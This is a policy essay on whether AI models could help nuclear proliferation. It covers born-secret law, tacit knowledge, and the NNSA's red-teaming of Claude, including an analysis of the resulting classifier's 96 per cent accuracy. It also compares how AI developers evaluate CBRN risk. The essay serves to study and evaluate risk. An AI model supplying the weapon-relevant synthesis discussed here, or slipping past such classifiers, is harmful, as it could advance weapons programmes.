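In its redactions to the Nth Country reports, the Department of Energy withheld the list of sources that the physicists had used. Each source was public, but a list of the useful ones would save a weapon designer a great deal of searching. A good language model saves its users searching in much the same way.

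### United States v. Progressive

The US government has gone to court only once against a private party that refused to keep Restricted Data secret. In 1979 it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the writer Howard Morland. Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, and had no access to secret documents. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

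The judge, Robert Warren, had misgivings but granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks an action until a court can fully decide the case. Others published essentially the same information later that year. The government dropped the suit before any court had fully decided it, and the injunction ended.

The case therefore left the main constitutional question unanswered. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under one test from that case, the government can block a publication only if it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. An article about bomb design fits this test poorly. The damage might be irreparable if a reader built a weapon, but the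 reader would first need fissile material and probably years of work. A higher court could have found that nuclear weapons justify an exception, or that Congress cannot make secret the conclusions a citizen draws from public sources. A temporary order from one district judge does not bind other courts on either point.

The government held up the article for months, so the law had force. But the government failed to keep the information secret, because a court order against one magazine could not stop everyone else who had worked it out from publishing it.

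### A model trained on public text

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University apply this law to AI. They think a model that gave instructions for building a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, and that its developer would face a high chance of liability even if every source was public. Whether the Constitution allows such liability is even less certain than it was for Morland, because by 2025 the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether a model's output counts as speech.

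For the simplest kind of model, one trained on ordinary public text, what counts as secret depends largely on whether the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Zhang and Henderson suggest that published weights might be born secret if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. This distinction is sensible in practice but odd in theory, because a filter does not change what the weights contain and the definition of Restricted Data does not depend on filters. It makes more sense as a distinction about communication, since a company that publishes its weights can no longer control who learns what they contain.

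If such a model does contain Restricted Data, the developer holds that data without knowing what in the model is secret. Anyone may question a public model, but a tester without a clearance has no official guide to check the answers against. A tester who did obtain secret information could not lawfully pass it on, perhaps not even to a colleague trying to fix the model. The people who can judge the answers work for the government, mainly at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories. Anthropic, which has worked with the NNSA on testing its models, accepts that the secrecy makes such assessments hard for a company to do alone.

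### A model trained on leaked documents

Developers train models on enormous collections of text that nobody has read in full, which could include classified documents that were stolen or that an official released by mistake. The legal status of these documents is clearer than that of a model's own conclusions. A leak does not declassify them, so the developer would hold Restricted Data in its training files and possibly in the model's weights.

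To remove the documents from its training data, a developer would first have to know which ones they were. Government reviewers could identify them, but naming a document would confirm that it was genuine and important. Livermore banned conversation between the physicists and the committee to prevent that kind of hint. Cleared officials could instead search the training files themselves and delete what they found without explanation, but the company would have to give the government access to some of its most valuable data.

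Warning the developer also has a drawback, because the criminal provisions depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe. A company that has received a letter about the leaked file is in a much weaker legal position than one that knows nothing of it, so a company that puts legal caution first might prefer not to ask.

Official reviewers can also misjudge what is secret. The National Security Archive has appealed some redactions in the second Nth Country report, arguing that the Department of Energy may have withheld facts it had previously released. A developer who relied on an official list of what is secret would repeat its inconsistencies.

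### A model that combines public facts

A model might also produce secret information that no document in its training data contained. The government made a similar claim about Morland in the *Progressive* case. The output could be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it, because the definition depends on the information's content, not its source.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models can infer facts that nobody has stated to them. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on pairs of numbers linked by a mathematical function. No single pair was enough to identify the function, but the model could still write it as computer code, reverse it and combine it with others, all without writing out any reasoning. The functions were as simple as adding 14 to a number, which is far from weapon physics, but the model was also far weaker than today's.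 The result weakens the case for relying on deletion, because a model may still infer a dangerous fact after every document that states it has been removed, if enough hints remain elsewhere.

A current model working as an agent can search for documents, run calculations and revise its conclusions, much as Dobson and Selden did, so it does not need to have learned the hints in training. Zhang and Henderson single out systems capable of independent research because it is unclear when a synthesis of public information becomes secret.

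Livermore gave its physicists security clearances before they started, so they were allowed to hold the results. A company cannot do that for all its users. A user who receives a born-secret answer may not know it is classified, and the company may never see the conversation. The 1998 procedure required a personal signature from the secretary or deputy secretary, which suited an occasional invention by a private firm but could not work for every answer from a popular chatbot.

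Developers' own warnings could be used against them in court. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren seems to have treated the publisher's "reason to believe" as established once the government had shown that the information could cause harm. Zhang and Henderson point out that AI companies have publicly said their models might pose nuclear risks, which would make it easier to argue that they had reason to believe it. If courts accepted this argument, companies would have a motive to say less about the risks they find, which would weaken any safety policy that depends on candid reports from developers.

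### A government model trained on classified data

A model that the weapons laboratories train on their own secrets clearly involves Restricted Data. The laboratories have good reasons to want one. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories says that commercial models often do poorly on the NNSA's questions because the specialised data never leaves the laboratories.

Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes a prototype called Chandler, which Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore built together from data they cannot easily share. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own computers and sent only the weights to the others. Software averaged the three sets of weights and returned the result, and the process was repeated. An NNSA official said the agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets.

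Los Alamos National Laboratory also has a less far-reaching tool, a chat tool called Terrier that searches historic weapons documents on its classified network. Terrier leaves the documents in their files, where a system can in principle check each user's permission before showing a page. Training spreads information through a model's weights, and nobody can easily tell which weights hold which secret or remove one document from the model afterwards. The Chandler team is still studying how to ensure that its model does not memorise or reproduce the shared data. Until the team can show that, sharing the weights might amount to sharing some of the documents, even among people who all have clearances.

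This work is growing quickly. A week after President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI, NNSA (2025) asked companies and universities for ideas on developing AI with classified data and preparing that data for training. Its stated aims included faster weapons development and better non-proliferation work. By June 2026 the agency had an Amazon Web Services cloud system to host its first Genesis projects, the first such system authorised across the agency to process Secret/Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). The Pentagon has a similar plan for military secrets. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reported in March 2026 that companies' models could until then process such data but not be trained on it. Under the plan, company staff would need clearances to see the data.

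The laboratories can also create secrets that a model could learn. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that the laboratories' supercomputers can produce new data by simulating nuclear reactions and weapons effects. Any results that meet the definition of Restricted Data fall into that category as soon as the computer produces them.

A model trained on classified weapons reports is much easier to check lawfully than a commercial model, because the testers have clearances and can compare its answers with the original documents. Theft is the greater worry, since a thief could ask the model questions instead of having to read and understand the reports. It is sensible to guard the model's weights at least as closely as the most sensitive document used to train it.

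### Who could stop a release

The Atomic Energy Act gives the American government a firmer legal basis for intervening over nuclear secrets than it has for most other risks from AI. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to break the act, and the secretary of energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can use a subpoena to examine a suspect model's outputs. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported in June 2026 that the White House had no specific authority to block the release of models in general and relied on requests. The administration has since drawn up a framework for reviewing models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

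Unlike nuclear weapons design, cryptography is not covered by a born-secret law. Quist cites an earlier attempt by the National Security Agency (NSA) to extend the born-secret idea to cryptography by voluntary agreement. In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the agency's efforts to slow AI work on encryption as resembling a secret regulatory regime. The nuclear law, by contrast, sets out in public what it covers and who can enforce it.

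The Atomic Energy Act may also keep American states from making their own rules in this area. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear or other weapons, but the bill never became law. Zhang and Henderson think federal law might have overridden parts of it anyway, because the Act already governs nuclear information and has no clause preserving state powers. They want the federal government to publish clear thresholds and a process for evaluating models, since private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for the smaller ones that follow.

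### Whether secrecy still buys time

Secrecy has delayed a weapons programme before. In 1940, physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a paper showing that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

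Secrecy worked in that case because it left a rival's mistake uncorrected. A strong model might erode this kind of protection most, since it could check a calculation or suggest that a measurement looked wrong. Secrecy can also reveal information. A Soviet physicist noticed that American journals were printing few papers on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

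People who think secrecy protects little can point to the Nth Country Experiment, Phillips and the failure of the *Progressive* suit, all of which came before language models. Zhang and Henderson themselves doubt whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people gain access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to focus on later steps.

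How much it matters that design work takes time depends on what else a weapon-builder still needs. A state could easily finish three person-years of physics while it built an enrichment plant, so a model that did the work in a month would hardly bring the first weapon forward. A group that had just stolen fissile material might have to wait for the design, and any delay would give the authorities more time to find the material.

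That justifies some caution, particularly before a developer publishes weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Treating all nuclear physics as dangerous would obstruct students and engineers and protect very little. The National Security Archive exists to get documents released, and it thinks the reviewers probably withheld too much of the second Nth Country report, but even it finds it hard to fault special protection for weapon designs.

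## Tacit knowledge and organisation

The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did not have to build anything. A real programme has to turn drawings into parts and equipment into a working plant, and much of the skill this takes may not be in any document. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained by practice that cannot be fully written down. The usual example is riding a bicycle, because most riders could not explain how they stay upright.

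Tacit knowledge is different from secret knowledge, which is written down and can be copied by a spy, and from obscure knowledge, such as the scattered publications that Dobson and Selden found in the library. Language models can find obscure facts and perhaps infer some secret ones, but tacit knowledge is harder for them because there may be no text to learn it from. People do confuse the three, though. For example, a technique can seem tacit when an engineer could explain it but never wrote it down.

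The tacit knowledge a technique requires can also change over time. Dennis's article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal, gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and learn to use it. Much of the technician's skill is built into the equipment, and AI might replace other skills in the same way.

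### Weapon design as a craft

In the best-known study of tacit knowledge in this field, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued that weapons skill can die out. In their view, if design stopped and no younger generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original process of invention.

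Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought building a bomb would be easy once the material existed. The first plan, in 1942, provided for 43 people. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* puts the technical staff at about 3,000 less than three years later, a higher figure than Wellerstein's chart shows. Most of the unexpected work was practical engineering. That doesn't prove that the missing knowledge was tacit, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, might have supplied some of it.

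They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers had some of the world's most powerful computers, but said they still needed judgement to know when to trust the results. One had tried and failed to put that judgement into a classified textbook. A recruit with the right physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee said the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. In 2005 Linton Brooks, the head of the NNSA, told Slate in *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service "could all be carried in one bus".

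Designers had a reason to stress the importance of judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and wanted to show that computers could not replace tests. But the minority who favoured a ban also accepted that judgement mattered. A more serious limit of this evidence is that almost all the designers had worked on very refined weapons, which leave little room for error, so their experience may not apply to cruder ones.

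The evidence from countries that tried to copy existing bombs is harder to dismiss. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow a detailed description of the first American bomb. The Soviet team had Stalin's full support but still took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and still took five years. The British programme had planned for an atomic research staff of under 400 but ended up with more than 5,000. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a complete, tested bomb design, yet Pakistan apparently needed several years to master it.

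These programmes were also producing their own fissile material, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from a lack of skill. The Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, seems to offer clearer evidence because it could use American stocks of material and had access to Los Alamos's records. Its first two tests failed badly. Dennis attributes this largely to missing tacit knowledge, but Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so its designers' ambition may be the whole explanation. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which is awkward for their argument.

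Dennis concludes more modestly that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but that it causes more early failures, raises the cost and adds years, which gives other governments time to notice and act. This conclusion fits the record better. If AI supplied the missing skill, those governments would mainly lose some of that time.

### Why later programmes took longer

Later nuclear weapons programmes took longer than earlier ones, even though textbooks, computers and machine tools had spread since 1945. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) counts seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten more that launched projects after that, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average, six failed, and Iran's case was still open.

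Hymans attributes this to management. Weapons research needs large numbers of educated people to cooperate, solve problems and admit mistakes, and they do this best when their superiors respect their professional judgement. Many of the later programmes belonged to rulers who relied on threats and rewards. Their scientists learned to keep quiet and avoid blame, so pushing them harder made the work go worse.

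He finds other explanations insufficient. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when governments tightened export controls and inspections, but the slowdown had begun at least 20 years earlier. Money does not explain the slowdown either, since China succeeded during a period of famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. Dictatorship as such is also not enough to explain it, since Soviet physicists kept a good deal of autonomy in their work even under Stalin.

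The comparison covers only seventeen projects, and the later average rests on three successes. It is also easy to call a programme badly managed once it has failed. Secrecy could explain part of the difference, because every programme after China's was covert, and having to hide purchases and buildings slows a team down. Still, the comparison counts against the view that wider access to information must speed up proliferation, because access improved enormously between the two periods and any help it gave was not enough to prevent the slowdown.

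### Libya and Iraq

Libya bought everything on offer from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but a 2005 American government report found that it could not "put [the parts] together and make them work". After Muammar Gaddafi gave up the nuclear weapons programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

Khan said that Libya and Iran lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how to use what he sold them. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, adds that the plans were incomplete and didn't explain the designers' choices. He also says Libya may never have wanted a bomb very much and may have meant the programme partly as a bargaining chip. If so, the unopened crates are weaker evidence than they seem that Libya lacked the skill to use their contents.

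Iraq clearly wanted a bomb. It had a fairly large scientific workforce, searched the open literature thoroughly and bought a lot of equipment from Western companies. But according to Hymans, it spent $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

Saddam Hussein had jailed or dismissed many of his nuclear officials and scientists before 1981. That year Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Saddam released his leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest to run a dedicated weapons project. The project went well until the mid-1980s, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took control. Kamel set impossible deadlines, made rival teams repeat each other's work and demanded changes of method that made earlier work useless. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years,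 but he was afraid to say so and told Kamel one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, an expensive part cracked on its first run.

MacKenzie and Spinardi blame Iraq's slow progress mainly on a shortage of skilled people, while Hymans blames the way Kamel treated them. The two accounts fit together quite well, because people who keep having to start again do not build up much skill. The Israeli raid may also have slowed the project by closing off its likely source of plutonium. Libya had equipment but too few people who could use it, whereas Iraq had many such people and wasted their work. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* identifies personal rule as a common cause, because both men weakened state institutions to protect their own power, which left them few means of managing a complicated technical project.

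### What AI could replace

A current language model could have given Libya's engineers some help by explaining what the equipment was for, translating manuals and suggesting why a machine was not working. Unlike blueprints, it could also have answered follow-up questions. Allison and Herzog expect models to lower the tacit knowledge barrier by guiding less experienced staff through the work. In their worst case, advanced systems could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. They infer this from the general progress of AI and have no trials with novices to support it.

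Other kinds of AI, based on machine learning, can learn a skill from examples without anyone putting it into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major obstacle to artificial intelligence, which was reasonable when programmers had to write out the rules. Staff at American weapons plants judged some work by eye because no instrument did it as well. A camera and a predictive model might learn to make the same judgement, given enough pictures of good and bad results. A newcomer would not have those pictures, just as it would not have centrifuge records. Bajema and Zarka argue more generally that AI can directly affect a step in weapons development only after somebody has turned that step into data or handed it to a machine that software can control.

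Robots could do more than chatbots to speed the spread of tacit knowledge. This knowledge spreads slowly because each person has to learn it, and a skilled machinist takes years to train. A robot stores what it has learned as software, so a second robot can load the same skill in minutes. Both robots and AI agents improved quickly in 2026, and today's limits may not last.

But robots also have to be trained, and manufacturers train them for jobs that customers pay for, such as machining, assembly and handling chemicals. A weapons programme needs many of the same trades, and MacKenzie and Spinardi counted civil industry as a source of useful skill. So commercial robots might well make up for a weak industrial workforce. They would help least with the few tasks found only in weapons work, because those tasks have no commercial market and the records of them are secret.

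The need for physical trials, like the lack of data, is a reason to doubt that AI can replace experience. The American laboratories had the best records in the world, yet their designers still thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the measured result. When the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, staff began to trust their calculations more. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, they found that they had badly underestimated one important effect. People who rely on a fluent AI model could also trust its predictions too much, especially if nobody around them has seen a real device fail.

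Ordinary plant work has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A model can suggest reasons why a machine is vibrating, but somebody has to change something and run the machine again. Agents can make the thinking between trials much faster, but they do little to shorten the trials or reduce the parts and material used up when one goes wrong.

Better advice would have helped even less with Obeidi's fear of Hussein Kamel. Obeidi already had a sensible estimate but was too frightened to give it. Even if an AI model had produced the same estimate, someone would still have had to show it to Kamel.

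If Hymans is right that bullying ruins a programme by demoralising its staff, replacing some of them with software should help, because software cannot be demoralised. A smaller team would also be easier to keep loyal and to hide. These benefits could be considerable in design and calculation, where AI agents can already do much of the work. They would be smaller in a plant that still needs hundreds of technicians, and using software would not stop a ruler from changing the plan every six months.

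### Whether states can absorb it

Montgomery doubts that AI will make much difference to proliferation overall. A new technology has to reach a country, come into regular use there, fit into the existing programme and survive other governments' responses, and any of these steps can fail. States also differ in what he calls absorption capacity, which includes money, the ability to experiment and a mature organisation. The states that most want outside help are often the least able to use it.

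Montgomery's evidence is the record of nuclear assistance. States or suppliers transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. Help could even slow a programme down. He cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete a centrifuge design based on the plans Khan had stolen, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simpler machines of their own.

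Allison and Herzog reply that these cases all involve specialised hardware, whereas general-purpose AI is already everywhere. They expect most states to have people who know how to use it before any weapons programme begins. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations.

They are right that AI itself is easy to absorb. Libya could have given its engineers a chatbot without creating a new institution. But the comparison with Ukraine is weaker than it looks. Drone racers already knew how to fly drones, which was the skill the army wanted. Someone who is good at using AI does not necessarily know how to run an enrichment plant, and weak states have trouble absorbing the plant.

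A government without its own experts also has trouble knowing whom to believe. After the Second World War, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, recruited scientists from Nazi Germany and put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of his nuclear programme. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. He discovered his mistake when the claim was ridiculed abroad. A good AI model would give far better advice than Richter did, but a government in Perón's position would still need people who could check that advice and a leader willing to hear that the work had failed.

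## Measuring what AI adds, and the comparison with biological and chemical weapons

A government that relied on an AI model for nuclear advice would need experts who could check it. Measuring how much that advice adds requires the same kind of expert, and most of them work for governments under strict secrecy. This is one reason the debate over AI and nuclear weapons has produced so few measurements.

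### What a test would have to measure

Uplift is a comparison, so a test of it has to specify an actor, a task, a baseline and an outcome. Changing any one of them can change the result.

The choice of actor matters because the same model would help a physics student, a centrifuge engineer and a government ministry by different amounts. The task tested should be one that hinders that actor's progress. Explaining fission is a poor test because no weapons programme has failed for lack of a textbook explanation of it.

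Companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021, while Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. Suppose that on some agreed scale a person scores 20 with the tools of 2021, 50 with the models already on the market and 52 with a new one. The uplift is 32 points against the 2021 baseline, which measures how much AI has changed in total, but only 2 against the models already on the market, which measures what this release would change. A company that looked only at the smaller figure could judge every release harmless even as many small increases added up to a large one. Both frameworks nevertheless let the company consider other developers' models when it decides how strong its own safeguards must be.

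The hardest part to measure is what people can do with a model's help. In biology, testers can give novices a harmless stand-in for a dangerous organism and see who completes the laboratory work. Testers cannot give volunteers plutonium, and an enrichment plant takes years to build. Tests of AI's nuclear risk therefore rely on substitutes, such as experts' grades for a model's answers. A high grade is evidence that the model supplies correct information, but not that the user could act on it.

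OpenAI ran a test of this kind on o1, its 2024 reasoning model. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects, screened for experience in government and industry, questioned a version without safety training. Specialists can recognise a good answer, but the company most needs to know how much the model helps novices. The law on Restricted Data also limits what specialists with clearances may tell the company about its model's answers.

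### Stewart's framework of 2024

Stewart (2024) made an early attempt to divide the problem into parts in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Stewart identified five ways a language model might help with production: outlining a process, troubleshooting it, writing code to simulate it, designing parts, and sending designs to a manufacturer. He wanted evaluators to ask whether the model did something new or merely repackaged what was online, whether it could pass on tacit knowledge, whether blocking the output would be proportionate and practical, and whether the law already prohibited it.

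Stewart thought an outline of a process added so little to what books and websites already offer that restricting it would usually be disproportionate. He expected simulation code to be one of the main areas where models could help. On troubleshooting, he pointed out that export controls cover technical assistance as well as goods, so a chatbot that helped a foreign user with a controlled technology might put its owner in breach.

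The questions remain useful, but some of the answers are out of date. In early 2024 Stewart wrote that language models were unable to design real-world items, and that it would be foolhardy to rely on one for any critical task. He also warned that such limits might disappear quickly, and several of them have. Models now write and run code over long periods and can diagnose faults from images and log files. An evaluator who tested only whether a model could outline a process would miss most of what has changed since.

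### The tests by Anthropic and the NNSA

Anthropic dealt with the secrecy problem by working with the NNSA, the government agency that runs the American weapons laboratories. The work began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw out harmful answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partners were also looking for safe ways to use Claude in top secret settings.

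The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators for separating worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. The company used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email.

Because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' private conversations, they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples supplied by the NNSA. Anthropic reports "hundreds" of these prompts, and CDO Magazine gives the number as 300. The NNSA compared the classifier's scores with the expected labels, Anthropic adjusted the system, and they repeated the process.

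In preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly, the source of the widely repeated 96 per cent figure. Anthropic has since run it on a portion of real Claude traffic and offered to share the approach with other developers.

Anthropic's announcement covers how well the classifier sorts conversations, but not what the government's testers concluded about Claude's nuclear knowledge. The people best qualified to measure uplift have therefore spent a year with the model without producing a published measurement. The NNSA thought the conversations were worth monitoring, which weakly suggests that it took the risk seriously.

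### What the 96 per cent figure means

The figure measures how well the classifier recognises a type of conversation. It does not measure the share of weapons projects that the classifier would stop, or whether Claude's answers would have helped anyone.

The test prompts were also unlike real traffic. The three published percentages are consistent only if about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. Out of 300, that would mean roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 benign ones, with about 11 of the harmful ones missed. The absence of false alarms among the 80 benign prompts is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 or 4 per cent.

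Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter because harmful conversations are rare, or in statistical terms have a low base rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude's users hold a million conversations on nuclear subjects and that 100 of them are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful ones. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred would be real. The same effect occurs whenever almost all the conversations examined are harmless.

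The classifier did raise false alarms when it was used on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified them as harmless. A classifier like this is therefore more useful for initial screening than for final decisions. The classifier also caught some deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know that it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red teamers had not written their prompts for the classifier, although company testers may not resemble people in a real weapons programme.

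Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and makes a more basic objection. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, she regards the promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

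Anthropic has published its reasons for the classifier. Models are becoming more capable, and the company wants to monitor whether they start to provide dangerous technical knowledge. It also argues that models need a way to tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones, because an overly cautious model would refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework.

Khlaaf is right that a filter cannot withhold information a model does not have, and the published results do not establish that Claude has such information. But she assumes that a model can be dangerous only by repeating secrets it has read, whereas a capable model may also work things out from public facts. The classifier might be useful even if Claude's answers were worthless, because someone who persistently seeks help with a weapon reveals something about their intentions, and the company can investigate the account. That benefit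 is limited to services that run a classifier, and people who download an open model do not have to use one.

### How the companies treat nuclear risk

The first version of OpenAI's framework, a beta, tracked all four CBRN threats. The April 2025 version still tracks biological and chemical capabilities but moves nuclear and radiological ones to a new group of "research categories". OpenAI measures tracked capabilities in each major new model and must have safeguards ready when a model crosses a set threshold, but for research categories it promises only to develop its understanding of the threat and ways to measure it.

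To explain the move, OpenAI cited the classified knowledge and physical barriers involved, including access to fissile material, and concluded that outsiders could not fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk weapons questions and tests whether they do. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure it, and nuclear risk seems to fail mainly on that condition. The change is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI considers the danger small.

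OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the same position. It lists all four CBRN threats among its systemic risks, but the capability levels that would trigger concern refer only to biological and chemical threats, and the passage on nuclear weapons repeats the reasoning of 2025. OpenAI (2026) also says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach.

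Google's framework of April 2026 sets the same two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches the critical level when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale, and the lower level when the additional harm is significant but not severe. This wording fits a small group attempting a biological attack better than it fits nuclear proliferation, where specialists expect well-resourced states to gain the most from AI.

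Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has detailed sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear or radiological ones. The NNSA may still be testing, since classified results would not appear in a public document. Outsiders have much more to examine in chemistry and biology. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers assessed how Anthropic had reached its finding and encouraged the company to develop new tests with third parties.

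xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was blunter. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) it stated that it did not evaluate nuclear or radiological capabilities at all, and cited the strength of existing controls on proliferation. This is the fissile material argument turned into a testing policy. It is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones, whose materials are much more widespread. It also leaves the company with no earlier result to compare with if a later model turns out to be surprisingly good.

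### What specialists expected

Expert opinion is the main substitute where measurements are missing. Bajema and Zarka's year-long study is the most systematic example covered here. It looked five to ten years ahead and followed each type of weapon from research through acquisition, production and weaponisation to delivery. Its survey had about 150 questions, and most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

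Bajema and Zarka sum up their verdict on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". Their expert respondents thought AI would improve and speed up existing programmes but would not give a programme to somebody who lacked one. In research, they thought predictive models could help with simulation and numerical codes if good data were available, while language models would do less for specialised or classified designs. In acquisition and production, AI might improve maintenance and supply chains, or help a buyer conceal purchases. At later stages, it might improve weapon design and missile guidance.

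Many of the experts added that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably in no position to act on the answers. This argument is persuasive for a lone amateur but less so for a team. A nuclear programme involves dozens of trades, and a good metallurgist may need basic help with electronics. A model could help fill such gaps between specialisms precisely because the questions are elementary.

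Bajema and Zarka relied on expert opinion because there were few real cases to study. They say the barriers might fall faster under some conditions, for example if models master the underlying science or work through capable robots. They recommend that governments measure a wide range of models frequently.

### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons compared

Developers often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, which can make a finding about one type look like a finding about all of them. The comparison below draws mainly on Bajema and Zarka. The entries on scale of harm also reflect OpenAI's judgement that biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones.

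| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | HEU or plutonium, very hard to make or obtain | Organisms or toxins; controls on dangerous ones, but living agents can multiply | Precursor chemicals, many with ordinary uses; large quantities are hard to obtain |
| Equipment | Specialised plant, costly and subject to export controls | Laboratory equipment, widely sold and increasingly automated | Industrial chemical equipment and protection for workers |
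| Digitised data | Basic science is public; design and test data are mostly secret | Large genetic and protein datasets, some of them private | Extensive data on structures, reactions and toxicity |
| Commercial overlap | Limited, in a slow-moving and tightly regulated industry | Very large, through medicine and biotechnology | Large, through the chemical industry |
| Detectability | Fissile material production is conspicuous; design work is not | Low, because the work can resemble legitimate research | Intermediate; bulk purchases and accidents can expose it |
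| Scale of harm | One weapon can devastate a city | From a few victims to millions if an agent spreads | Usually local, and dependent on quantity and delivery |

The entries on data and commercial overlap best explain why developers concentrate on biology. AI improves where there are plenty of examples to learn from and customers willing to pay, and biology has both. A model that designs better proteins for a drug company may acquire a dangerous skill by accident. Hardly any commercial customers need a model skilled in nuclear weapon design, and most of the data it would learn from are secret.

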